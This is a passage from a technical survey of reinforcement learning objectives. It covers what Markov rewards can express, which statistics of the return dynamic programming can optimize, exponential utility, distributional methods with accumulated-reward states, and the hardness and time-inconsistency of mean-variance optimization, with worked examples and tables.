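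But the designer has to know beforehand that the lift is the best choice, so the reward doesn't help find the solution. The method also fails for policies that have to randomize. Skalse and Abate prove that under any Markov reward, the best policies are exactly those that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is best under such a reward, then always playing rock is best too. The same problem arises for the agent in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, which took a risky action one time in four to stay within a limit on variance.

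*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under each of three definitions of a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. The definitions are a set of acceptable policies, an order over policies, and an order over trajectories of a fixed length. Either order may leave some pairs unranked. An order over trajectories can express a task such as "reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or failing that, the halfway point within 20."

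One of their examples resembles a robot that passes two doors and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order (LR or RL). If each turn has its own reward, LR and RL together earn as much as LL and RR together, so LR and RL can't both be best unless LL and RR tie with them. A memory of the first turn solves this. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom.

The requirement is easier to meet if acceptable policies don't have to be equally good. Suppose only RR is unacceptable. If LL, LR and RL all have to tie for best, RR ties with them. If they only have to beat RR, a reward of 0 for each left turn and −1 for each right turn is enough. The totals are then 0 for LL, −1 for LR and RL, and −2 for RR.

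Abel and colleagues also give an exception to the claim that a reward can always single out one policy. In one example, two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. From the initial state, both earn the same return under every reward, so neither can be strictly best. This rarely matters in practice, because no one could tell the two apart by watching them.

Their most practical result is an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It first computes the expected discounted number of visits to each state under each acceptable policy and under every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these visits, so each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Standard methods solve such systems quickly, but the problem becomes NP-hard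 if the reward may take only a limited set of values.

Abel and colleagues tested small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and fewer sets had one as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably harder to express than the tasks people want, so these results are a poor guide to how often a reward can express a real task.

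The algorithm needs to know the environment. One reward can sometimes serve several environments, but Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both. They also consider only deterministic policies, which excludes a coin flip between two steady policies. This is why the algorithm could find a reward that ranks the goods lift above the corridor, even though no reward ranks all policies by variance.

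Skalse and Abate require the complete ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to compare the imperfect policies that training does produce. The reward for the goods lift, for example, gives −1 to both the crowded corridor and the courtyard, which is slower but has a clear hall. An agent that hasn't learned to take the lift therefore has no reason to prefer either. But few designers need the exact order of a thousand bad policies, so a reasonable requirement lies somewhere between identifying the best policy and ranking them all.

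### Seventeen ways of stating an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare every pair of their seventeen ways of stating objectives by which complete rankings each can express. Each of the five ways in this table can express some ranking that the other four can't.

| Method | What it measures | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Average discounted reward, where the reward also depends on a finite memory | A tiny change in the policy can change the score only slightly |
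| Linear temporal logic | Chance that an episode satisfies a yes-or-no formula | Can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment |
| Limit average | Long-run average reward per step | Ignores differences that occur only early on |
| Regularized reward | Average reward minus a term for how the policy spreads its choices | Has no memory of earlier steps |
| Function of the average return | Any function applied to a single average | Policies with equal averages always tie |

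A function of several average rewards is more expressive and can reproduce any ranking based on a number computed from the whole distribution over episodes, such as variance or CVaR. But the designer may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would mean 40,000 rewards for a grid of 100 squares with four moves in each.

The result also holds only for policies that choose actions based on the current state alone. Suppose an agent picks 0 or 10 at each of two steps. If it flips one coin and uses the result for both steps, its return is 0 or 20, with a variance of 100. If it flips a new coin at each step, the variance is 50. Both agents take each action equally often at each step, so any averages taken over single steps are the same for both. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes for policies with memory. They also suspect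 that no one can optimize the most expressive methods in general.

### Rewards learned from people

These limits also apply when the reward is learned instead of written by hand. In *reward learning*, people judge an agent's attempts, a model learns to predict the judgments, and the agent trains on the model's output. Subramani and colleagues mention a simulated robot that learned to do backflips this way. In many such methods the model scores each step, which assumes that a Markov reward can express what people want. Skalse and Abate warn that this assumption will often be wrong.

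More data doesn't help a reward model learn a preference that its form can't express. A model that scores one step at a time can't learn that the judges dislike jolts, and even a model that scores whole episodes can't represent a preference for consistent results across episodes. It is an open question how much harm it does to approximate such preferences with a Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate suggest looking for a bound on the worst-case loss.

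In an Alignment Forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley compare the pebble collector to an AI safety thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips pursues that goal without limit. They want agents to receive separate rewards for safety, law and ethics, together with a function that describes how to trade them off. They say a single reward can enforce a safety threshold, but then something outside the agent has to keep the running totals and give the reward only at the end of the episode. They add that human preferences can change quickly, and that an agent with only a combined reward would behave badly while it relearned.

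As evidence, Vamplew and colleagues cite their own work on side effects, where on some problems they needed much more time and effort to tune a single-reward agent to behave safely than an agent with several rewards. That shows a practical advantage, though they also expect the amount of computation to rise with the number of objectives. The designer must also still choose the right rewards, because a forgotten safety goal is missing whether the rewards are kept separate or added together.

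## Which statistics of the return can be optimized step by step

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest average return by storing one number per state. Whether it works for another statistic depends on whether the task is *policy evaluation*, which computes the statistic for a given policy, or *planning*, which searches for the policy that optimizes it. For the average return, nearly the same recursion does both. Dynamic programming can also compute the variance of a given policy's return by working backwards, but in general it can't find the policy with the lowest variance that way.

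### Computing a statistic for a given policy

In the original parcel task, the policy with the highest average return takes the corridor, then goes fast if the hall is clear and slow if it is crowded. A program can find the variance of this policy's return by storing, for each hall, the average of the remaining return and the average of its square.

| Hall | Average | Average square |
|---|---|---|
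| Clear (fast) | 9 | 144 |
| Crowded (slow) | 4 | 16 |
| Both, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | 8 | 118.4 |

The corridor adds a reward of −1. For a fixed reward r followed by a random remainder Z,

E[(r + Z)²] = r² + 2r E[Z] + E[Z²],

so the average squared return from the depot is 1 − 16 + 118.4 = 103.4. The average return is 7, and the variance is 103.4 − 49 = 54.4, as in the ten sample episodes. Variances alone would not have been enough, since the coin flip between "always 0" and "always 10" has a variance that neither policy has by itself.

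*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) calls a set of statistics *Bellman closed* if a single rule, which works in every environment, can compute their values in one state from the next reward and their values in the next states. The mean is closed by itself, and so is the pair of mean and variance. More generally, the first K *moments* (the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on) form a closed set for any K.

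Few other sets of statistics are closed, meaning that they can be computed from the next reward and the same statistics of the return after it. Rowland and colleagues consider statistics that are averages of a fixed function of the return. They prove that, with discounting, the only finite closed sets of this kind are equivalent to sets of moments. Without discounting, exponential functions, alone or multiplied by powers, also qualify. The probability that an undiscounted return exceeds 10 is not closed. If the next reward is 3, it depends on the probability that the remaining return exceeds 7, and if the next reward is 2, on the probability that it exceeds 8. Each threshold requires others, and no finite list covers all environments. Powers avoid this problem because (r + Z)², where r is the next reward and Z is the remaining return, expands into terms in Z² and Z plus a constant.

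Percentiles are not averages of a fixed function, so they need a separate argument. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with medians. Half of all episodes lead to a state that returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its median is 1. The rest lead to a state that returns 0 with probability 0.6 and some number k between 0 and 1 otherwise, so its median is 0. Overall, 40% of episodes return 0, 20% return k and 40% return 1, so the median is k. The two states' medians are 1 and 0 whatever k is, so the overall median cannot be computed from them.

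In 2023, Marthe and colleagues knew of no closed set that contained a percentile or CVaR. Cho and colleagues have since stated a theorem that no finite set of statistics containing a percentile is closed. The theorem has to exclude artificial statistics, because a single number with infinitely many digits could encode a whole distribution, though no practical program could use such a number. The theorem doesn't settle whether a finite closed set can contain CVaR.

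The largest and smallest possible returns, by contrast, are closed, because the largest return from a state can be found by adding each possible reward to the largest return from the state that follows and taking the maximum. Cho and colleagues point out that the largest return is still hard to learn, because the agent sees only a sample of next states and may miss the one with the highest return. Moments can be estimated without bias from such a sample.

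### What planning requires

A planning program compares the actions available in a state by the statistic of the return that follows each one, keeps the best action, and moves back a step. Marthe and colleagues investigate for which statistics this procedure always produces the best policy. They derive two requirements, one from each operation in the recursion.

The first operation averages over next states. In the earlier example, a sure 4 beat a coin flip between 0 and 12 when judged by the mean of the worst half of episodes, but lost to it once each was mixed with a sure 12. Now suppose that half of all episodes return 12 immediately, and the agent chooses between the sure 4 and the coin flip in the other half. The program compares the two options by themselves and keeps the sure 4, although the coin flip would be better for the whole policy. To rule this out, the order of two options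 must stay the same when both are mixed with a third, as the independence axiom requires.

The second operation adds a reward. Suppose the aim is a return of at least 5, and the agent chooses between the same two options. The coin flip succeeds half the time and the sure 4 never does. If the agent has already earned 2, the sure 4 always succeeds, while the coin flip still succeeds only half the time. The program works backward, so it makes the choice before it reaches the earlier reward. Adding the same amount to both options must therefore not reverse their order either. Marthe and colleagues call this the *translation property*.

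| Objective | Survives mixing | Survives adding a constant |
|---|---|---|
| High mean | yes | yes |
| High exponential utility | yes | yes |
| High average square root of the return | yes | no |
| High chance of reaching a fixed threshold | yes | no |
| Low variance | no | yes |
| High percentile | no | yes |
| High CVaR | no | yes |

Marthe and colleagues prove that, without discounting and without extra information in the state, the mean and exponential utilities are the only continuous statistics that this procedure can always optimize. (A statistic is continuous here if small changes in the distribution of returns change it only slightly. Rescaled versions that rank policies in the same way count as the same statistic.)

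The proof first uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A continuous statistic that survives mixing must rank policies by the average of some function f of the return. Now take a coin flip between 0 and h, and let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good. If adding x to everything changes nothing, then a coin flip between x and x + h must be as good as a sure x + φ(h):

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)), for every x and h.

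The square root fails this test. Under it, a coin flip between 0 and 100 is as good as a sure 25. Adding 100 to both outcomes should raise that sure amount to 125, but it raises it to about 145.7. Differentiating the equation twice with respect to h and setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = βf′(x), with the same constant β for every x. The solutions are straight lines (β = 0) and exponentials (β ≠ 0).

Cho and colleagues object that the second half of this proof assumes the statistic is an average of f. The objection seems misplaced, because Marthe and colleagues first derive that form from the mixing requirement.

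Requiring continuity excludes one useful objective, maximizing the worst-case return. The worst case isn't continuous because an outcome with a probability of one in a million can determine it. Mixing both options with a third can turn a strict preference into a tie, but it never reverses the order, so a program can still work backwards by adding the worst reward to the worst next value.

### Exponential utility

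The exponential utility of a random return Z is

U(Z) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)].

A negative λ makes the agent cautious, a positive λ makes it seek risk, and the value approaches the mean as λ approaches 0. The logarithm converts the result back into units of reward, so a sure 7 has a value of 7. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published the method for optimizing it in 1972. For action a in state s, the value is

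Q(s, a) = U(R) + (1/λ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(λ × best Q in s′),

where R is the immediate reward and the sum runs over next states. The reward separates from the rest because exp(λ(R + Z)) = exp(λR) × exp(λZ).

Driving fast in the clear hall earns 12 with probability 7/8 and −12 with probability 1/8. With λ = −0.1, the average of exp(−0.1R) is 0.875 × 0.301 + 0.125 × 3.320 = 0.679. Its logarithm is −0.388, and dividing by −0.1 gives driving fast a value of 3.9. Driving slowly is worth 8, so the cautious robot drives slowly. We can then work backward to determine the choice at the depot, with the goods lift included.

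| Where the robot is | Action | Average return | Exponential value, λ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hall | Fast | 9 | 3.9 |
| Clear hall | Slow | 8 | 8 |
| Crowded hall | Fast | 0 | −5.9 |
| Crowded hall | Slow | 4 | 4 |
| Depot | Corridor, then best action | 7 | 6.1 |
| Depot | Courtyard, then best action | 6 | 5 |
| Depot | Goods lift | 7 | 7 |

The lift and the corridor have the same average return, but the lift has a higher exponential value. The robot still stores only one number per state.

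If the return has a normal distribution, its exponential utility is the mean plus ½λ times the variance. (Marthe and colleagues print the formula without the ½.) An exponential utility can therefore approximate a trade-off between mean and variance, but the approximation can be poor when returns are far from normal. The original policy, which drives fast through a clear hall, has a mean of 7 and a variance of 54.4. The formula gives 7 − 2.7 = 4.3, while the true exponential value is 2.9, because the exponential weights the rare collision more heavily than the variance does.

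An agent can also learn exponential utilities from experience, with a version of Q-learning that averages exponentials of the values instead of the values themselves. This can take a lot of data. Cho and colleagues cite a lower bound by Liang and Luo in which regret grows exponentially with the number of steps. Discounting breaks the recursion, because λ then has to change from one step to the next.

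### Learning the whole distribution

*Distributional reinforcement learning* stores an estimate of the entire distribution of returns for each state and action. The recursion has the same form as before. It mixes the return distributions of the next states, shrinks the returns by the discount, and shifts them by the reward. Storing the exact distribution quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Programs therefore compress the distribution after each update, usually to a fixed number of percentiles or to probabilities on a fixed grid of returns.

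The compression causes errors because neither representation is Bellman closed. Rowland and colleagues prove a bound on the average error over K stored percentiles that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 640/K. For 200 percentiles, the number the QR-DQN agent stores, the bound is 3.2 on returns that range from −10 to 10. Rowland and colleagues also note that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice.

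Marthe and colleagues bound the error for undiscounted returns, and their bound grows with the square of the episode's length. They tested it on a chain of 70 steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with 1,000 stored points. The true error in the distribution was about half the bound. For the mean of the worst 10% or 25% of episodes, the error grew quadratically, as predicted, but was several times smaller than the bound.

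The update must also handle the stored numbers correctly. Rowland and colleagues tried storing *expectiles*, which generalize the mean in the way that percentiles generalize the median. A first version treated the stored expectiles as if they were sampled returns, and the learned variance collapsed to zero. They fixed this by constructing a distribution with those expectiles before each update. On 57 Atari games, an agent with 11 expectiles had a higher mean score, relative to human players, than QR-DQN with 200 percentiles. That comparison used three runs per method and measured ordinary game scores, so it doesn't provide evidence about cautious objectives.

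In planning, the limit remains even with perfect knowledge of the distributions. Marthe and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealized program that stores every distribution exactly and picks the action whose distribution has the best statistic. In the example with the worst half of episodes, this program still picks the sure 4 over the coin flip, because the comparison leaves out the other half of episodes, which return 12. More detail about the future of one state doesn't include information about other branches or rewards already received.

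Agents that choose actions by CVaR or similar statistics reportedly sometimes learn faster or reach higher average returns, perhaps because they explore differently. Such an agent may be useful even if it isn't optimal for the statistic it uses.

### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

If the state includes the accumulated reward, the agent knows what it has earned when it chooses an action, so the translation property is no longer needed. Suppose the goal is to maximize the parcel robot's chance of a return of at least 7, and the goods lift is out of service.

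| Route and hall | Reward so far | Still needed | Best action | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, clear | −1 | 8 | Slow | 100% |
| Corridor, crowded | −1 | 8 | Fast | 50% |
| Courtyard, clear | −3 | 10 | Fast | 87.5% |

In the clear hall, the right speed depends on the route. The robot succeeds with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 through the corridor and 0.875 through the courtyard, so it should take the corridor. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses this kind of backward recursion for threshold probabilities. Its extra state variable is the remaining threshold, and the final value is 1 if that threshold has not fallen below zero and 0 otherwise. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for risk measures applied to an episode's total cost, showing that some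 optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the accumulated cost.

Ávila Pires and colleagues develop the general theory. They call the accumulated reward *stock* and let it start at any value C₀. After each reward it becomes

Cₜ₊₁ = (Cₜ + Rₜ₊₁) / γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, so Cₜ plus the discounted return still to come always equals (C₀ + the whole return) / γᵗ. The starting stock, C₀, can encode a target. An agent that tries to bring C₀ plus the return to zero will aim for a return of 3 if C₀ is −3, so the same trained agent can collect one apple or three, depending on C₀.

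Mixing return distributions can still cause problems, because the accumulated reward contains no information about how other episodes turned out. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their distributional dynamic programming method can optimize every expected utility when episodes have a fixed maximum length and rewards are not discounted. They also prove that if mixing can reverse how a statistic ranks return distributions, the method fails to optimize that statistic in some environment. CVaR is such a statistic, but it can be reduced to an expected utility by searching over starting values for the accumulated reward.

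For episodes that never end, their guarantee also requires that the statistic changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution. In one of their examples, where this condition fails, an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or stop for a reward of 1, and its only aim is a return above zero. Waiting one more step does no harm as long as the agent stops eventually, so an agent that plans one step at a time can choose to wait every time and never stop.

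### Turning the objective back into a reward

Once the state includes the accumulated reward, Theorem 20 of Ávila Pires and colleagues gives a step reward for the average of a function f of the total:

new reward = α f(Cₜ₊₁) − f(Cₜ) + (1 − α) f(0).

The agent then maximizes the ordinary expected return of these new rewards, with α as the discount factor. Without discounting, α can be 1, and the formula reduces to the change in the running score. With discounting, f has to satisfy

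f(γc) = α f(c) + (1 − α) f(0), for every c and some α below 1.

The condition requires that multiplying all totals by γ does not change how f ranks gambles over them. It holds with α = γ for f(x) = −|x|, which penalizes the distance from a target. The new reward then simplifies to |Cₜ| − |Cₜ + Rₜ₊₁|, the amount by which the latest reward moves the agent towards its target. An agent that wants three apples and starts with a stock of −3 gets +1 for each of the first three and, without discounting, −1 for a fourth. The squared distance satisfies the condition with α = γ², but its slope is unbounded, so the guarantee covers only episodes of bounded length. Exponential utilities fail the condition. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that also storing the accumulated discount might remove the need for the condition.

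The theorem also shows that if an objective is not an expected utility, no reward on the enlarged state is equivalent to it. As with variance earlier, this is because expected return is always an average over episodes, and a larger state changes only what each episode's score can depend on.

Distributional planning can optimize slightly more objectives. One is "any negative return is unacceptable", which gives a policy 1 if its return is never negative and 0 otherwise. Mixing can't reverse this order, because a mixture is acceptable only if every part of it is. So the distributional method can optimize it when episodes have a maximum length and there is no discounting. But the objective isn't an expected utility, for the same reason that the rule about being on time in at least half of all episodes isn't. A policy that fails half the time scores the same as one that always fails, but lower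 than one that never fails.

Expressing the original objective exactly has little practical benefit. A designer can instead maximize the average of min(return, 0), which is an expected utility. This average is at most 0, and a policy reaches 0 only if its return is never negative. Maximizing it therefore finds an acceptable policy if one exists. If none exists, the original objective ranks all policies equally, so maximizing the average loses nothing by that objective. The average doesn't reproduce the original objective's complete ranking, but its own ranking is arguably better because it favors small, rare losses over large, frequent ones.

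### One agent, several targets

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea with DηN, a modified QR-DQN that takes the accumulated reward as an extra input. For each action, DηN estimates the distribution of the remaining return and adds the accumulated reward. It then picks the action with the highest average value of f over the resulting totals.

The first test used a 4 × 4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner, −1 in another, and a discount factor of 0.997. The agent had to produce a chosen return, with f(x) = −|x|. Across 30 training runs, it came within 0.15 on average of each of eight targets from −8 to 7. In a second grid with a discount factor of ½, it hit targets from 1 down to about 0.06 almost exactly by delaying when it collected the reward.

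They then trained the agent on the Atari game Pong, where each point won or lost gives a reward of 1 or −1.

| Target return | Average return | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

These are averages over 12 training runs. The agent came close to every target except the target of 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that it saw too little useful data about high scores. That target may also have been out of reach, because they had cut episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. They shortened episodes because discounting makes later points count for less. At 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the return by only 0.32, and one scored after a minute changes it by 0.07.

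Every objective in these experiments can be written as the average of a fixed function once the starting value is chosen, and DηN can't handle any others. By Theorem 20, an ordinary agent with the accumulated reward in its state and a suitable step reward could have optimized the same objectives. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the extra state variable works, but they don't test whether planning with distributions can do more than a reward can.

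### What the extra variable costs

With whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, an episode of 100 steps has 1,001 possible totals, so an exact table may need up to 1,001 values for every original state. If rewards are continuous, or if discounting gives nearly every sequence of rewards its own total, no table is large enough and the program must approximate. Marthe and colleagues describe such methods as needing much more computation in practice than ordinary dynamic programming.

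A learning agent also needs experience with many combinations of state and accumulated reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues started each training episode with a random accumulated reward, from −9 to 9 in Pong. In long episodes this didn't give enough variety, so they also changed the accumulated reward in recorded data. The game doesn't depend on that number, so one recorded sequence shows what would have happened from any starting value. They could not reproduce the Pong results without changing the recorded data this way.

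Estimation errors can harm performance more than usual. In another grid, the agent had to finish quickly while keeping its return above a limit. With the limit at −7, the best route took three steps. The agent averaged 3.4 steps when the penalty for breaking the limit had a weight of 50, and 6.0 when the weight was 500. An ideal agent would have behaved almost identically under both weights, but the larger weight magnified small errors in the estimated returns and made this agent too cautious.

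In a test with CVaR, the agent sometimes finished with a return of 0, a poor result at any level of caution. It had estimated zero expected shortfall for every action, so all actions tied and it chose at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ at each step pushed its negative stock further from zero, until no return it could still earn would make a difference.

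## Variance of the return

Ordinary dynamic programming cannot optimize variance even when the state includes the accumulated reward, because variance is not an expected utility. Including the accumulated reward still helps a lot, because the agent can then choose later actions that offset earlier good or bad luck.

### A lucky agent that gives up reward

Mannor and Tsitsiklis illustrate this with a task like the one from Bowling and colleagues, in which a coin toss gives a reward of 0 or 1 and the agent then adds 0 or 1. Here the agent can also skip the toss and stop immediately with 0. The goal is to maximize the average reward while keeping the variance at exactly zero.

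An agent that sees its total can again choose the opposite of the toss and always finish with 1. If the agent can't see its total, it has to make the second choice without knowing how the toss landed, so the return has some variance unless the agent stops immediately with a return of 0.

After a lucky toss, the first agent could finish with 2, but it settles for 1. It may do the same when variance is penalized rather than strictly limited. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the objective is the mean minus λ times the variance, this policy is worth 1.5 − 0.25λ. A policy that always finishes with 1 is worth 1, so it is better when λ exceeds 2. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may even seek losses later.

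If the return is money, this behaviour is hard to defend, because an agent that always adds 1 never ends up with less than one that evens out its return, and half the time it ends up with more. But sometimes a surplus is also harmful. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a process that deposits material on a surface. The manufacturer wants to deposit a lot but also wants all the components to be alike, so it makes sense to hold back after a thick start. Variance suits goals like this, but it is a poor way to express caution when only shortfalls matter.

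Another objection is that the agent would change its plan partway through the episode. Once the coin has landed on 1, no randomness remains, so an agent that reapplied the same objective would add 1. A goal with this property is called *time-inconsistent*, and *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) gives the mean-variance objective as the standard example of a goal that breaks dynamic programming even with ordinary discounting.

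One response is to commit to the plan before the toss. Another is to look for an *equilibrium* policy, which no later version of the agent would want to change. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) presents a way to learn such policies and tests it on mean-variance portfolios. But an agent that doesn't commit can do worse. In the coin task, it would know that it was going to add 1 whatever the coin showed, so tossing would score 1.5 − 0.25λ. If λ is above 6, that score is negative, so the agent stops at once with 0, whereas the plan to even out would have guaranteed 1.

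*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) removes the inconsistency by using the whole distribution of possible situations as the state. The agent then plans for lucky and unlucky outcomes together, and Bellman's principle holds again. For an investor who starts with a known amount of money, the resulting strategy is the one they would commit to in advance. The agent no longer changes its plan partway through, but it can still discard reward.

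### Why the best policy is hard to compute

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that mean-variance optimization is *NP-hard*, even when the agent knows all the probabilities. So no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description unless P equals NP, which is an open question.

The proof starts from *subset sum*, a puzzle in which the aim is to divide a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with the same total. This is possible for 3, 5, 6 and 8, because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6, but not for 3, 5, 6 and 10.

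The puzzle can be turned into a task in which half of all episodes end immediately with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent meets the numbers one at a time and chooses whether to gain or lose each amount. Since some episodes return 0, the variance can be zero only if they all do, so the gains and losses must cancel. The agent can achieve this with 3, 5, 6 and 8 by choosing +3, −5, −6 and +8, but no choice works with 3, 5, 6 and 10. A program that could always tell whether zero variance is possible could therefore solve the puzzle. Randomizing doesn't help, because every sequence of choices the agent might make would have to cancel.

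The puzzle is much easier when the numbers are small, because a program can keep a table of the totals it can reach. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the same idea for general tasks. If there are T steps and the rewards are whole numbers from −K to K, the accumulated reward has at most 2KT + 1 possible values. Their algorithms are *pseudopolynomial*, meaning that the running time is polynomial in K itself, not in the number of digits needed to write K. With 50 steps, there are at most 10,001 possible totals if K is 100, and about 100 trillion if K is a trillion.

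The method solves for the probability of each combination of state, reward total so far and action. The mean and the average square of the final total are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so linear programming can find the smallest average square for a fixed mean. Subtracting the squared mean then gives the smallest variance for that mean.

Finding the smallest variance is harder when the mean only has to be *at least* a certain value, because the smallest variance can go up and down as the mean increases. In an example from Tamar and colleagues, the agent earns 1 or −1 at each of two steps. It can get a total of 0 or 2 with no variance, but to get a mean of 1 it has to randomize, which gives a variance of at least 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found an approximate answer by solving the problem for a fine grid of means. They left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm could find the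 exact one.

For an agent that can't see its total, the problem is *strongly* NP-hard, so it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. The proof uses logic puzzles in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every clause on a list, such as "A, or not B, or C", holds. As before, some episodes end at once with 0. In the others, the environment picks a clause at random and the agent picks one of its terms, earning 1 for a plain term such as A and −1 for a negated term such as "not B". The agent then moves to a state for the term's variable, where it again earns 1 or −1.

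An agent that knew its total could always choose the opposite of what it had just earned and finish with 0. Without the total, the agent has to make the same choice for a variable whichever clause led to it. Choosing −1 corresponds to setting the variable to "true" and choosing 1 to "false", and the agent can finish with 0 every time only if some assignment of these values satisfies all the clauses.

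### Two samples for one gradient

Instead of looking for the best policy directly, an agent can improve its policy a little at a time. Let J be the average return and M the average squared return, so that the variance is V = M − J². Let S be the sum of the unscaled nudges ∇ log π in an episode. The formula for the slope of an average score then gives

∇J = E[G S] and ∇M = E[G² S],

so that

∇V = E[G² S] − 2 E[G] E[G S].

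The last term multiplies two averages, E[G] and E[G S]. If the agent estimates both from the same episode, it computes G × G S = G² S, which averages E[G² S] instead of E[G] E[G S]. Its estimate of ∇V then averages −E[G² S].

This can have the wrong sign. Suppose an agent gets 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. If a single logistic parameter sets that probability, the gradient of the outcome's log-probability with respect to the parameter is +0.6 when the agent gets 10 and −0.4 when it gets 0.

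- J = 4 and ∇J = 0.4 × 10 × 0.6 = 2.4
- ∇M = 0.4 × 100 × 0.6 = 24
- ∇V = 24 − 2 × 4 × 2.4 = 4.8

Making the 10 more likely raises the variance, because the variance is greatest at even odds. But the one-episode estimate averages −24, which has the wrong sign, so an agent using it to reduce the variance would increase it.

The solution is *double sampling*, which takes G from one episode and G S from another. Because the two episodes are independent, the average of the product of these quantities equals the product of their averages. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, do this by splitting each batch of episodes in half. They argue that the agent only has to run more episodes, so double sampling does not need a simulator that can replay the same step.

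Tamar and colleagues avoid the second sample by keeping running estimates of J and V, which they update faster than the policy. They prove that this method converges to a local optimum under standard conditions. They tested it on an investor who could buy a safe asset or a less liquid one that might default. Limiting the variance gave a safer policy with lower gains than maximizing the average return. Maximizing the Sharpe ratio gave a policy that almost never bought the riskier asset. They suggest that other measures of risk may be wiser.

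The squared returns also make the estimates noisy. If we add 100 to both returns in the example, the variance and its gradient stay the same, but G² S is now 7,260 or −4,000 instead of 60 or 0. The agent has to estimate the gradient, 4.8, as the difference between two averages of about 500. It can avoid this by subtracting an independent estimate of the mean before squaring, because E[(G − J)² S] also equals ∇V. The estimates are still noisy when the returns differ widely.

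Agents can also learn the variance of the remaining return from each state. In *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) do this for a fixed policy by learning the average remaining return and the average of its square together. Both are approximations, so the resulting variance can be negative. For example, if the estimated average is 10 and the estimated average square is 99, the variance is 99 − 100 = −1. They add a constraint to keep it positive. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) lists this approach alongside a newer one that learns the variance directly through its own recursion.

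### Choosing the mean in advance

The average squared distance of the return from any number y is

E[(G − y)²] = V + (J − y)²,

which is smallest when y equals the mean J. Therefore

J − λV = the largest, over y, of E[G − λ(G − y)²].

For a fixed y, the right-hand side is an expected utility, so dynamic programming can maximize it if the agent's state includes the accumulated reward. The proof that no reward expresses variance still holds, because the right y depends on the policy. If y is the mean return of the best policy, the reward ranks that policy first but undervalues policies with other mean returns.

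*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) builds an algorithm on this for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The state includes the gap between y and the reward earned so far. The agent receives the usual rewards and, at the end, a penalty of λ times the squared gap. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current y and setting y to that policy's mean return. Neither step can lower J − λV, and Xia and Yu prove that the process stops after finitely many rounds.

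It may stop in the wrong place. Here is the coin task again, with λ = 3:

| y | Best policy for that y | Mean | Variance | Mean minus 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 4/3 | Toss, then even out to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 4/3 | Toss, then always add 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Suppose the algorithm starts from the policy with the highest average return, which always adds 1. Its mean is 1.5, so y = 1.5. After a lucky toss, adding 1 is worth 2 − 3 × 0.5² = 1.25, and adding 0 is worth 1 − 3 × 0.5² = 0.25. The best policy for this y therefore still adds 1, so y does not change and the algorithm stops with an objective of 0.75, whereas evening out would have given 1. Starting from y = 0 is worse, because the agent then stops at once and its mean stays at 0.

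The algorithm gets stuck because it measures every alternative policy's deviations from the current policy's mean return. For a fixed policy, E[G − λ(G − y)²] is a parabola in y that peaks at that policy's mean. The best achievable value at each y is given by the highest parabola there, so the curve of best values can have several peaks. Alternating between optimizing y and optimizing the policy climbs one peak and stays there, even if another is higher.

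Changing the policy gradually doesn't help either. As the agent becomes less likely to add 1 after a lucky toss, the objective falls from 0.75 to 0.67 before rising to 1. A policy gradient method that started by always adding 1 would therefore also keep doing so.

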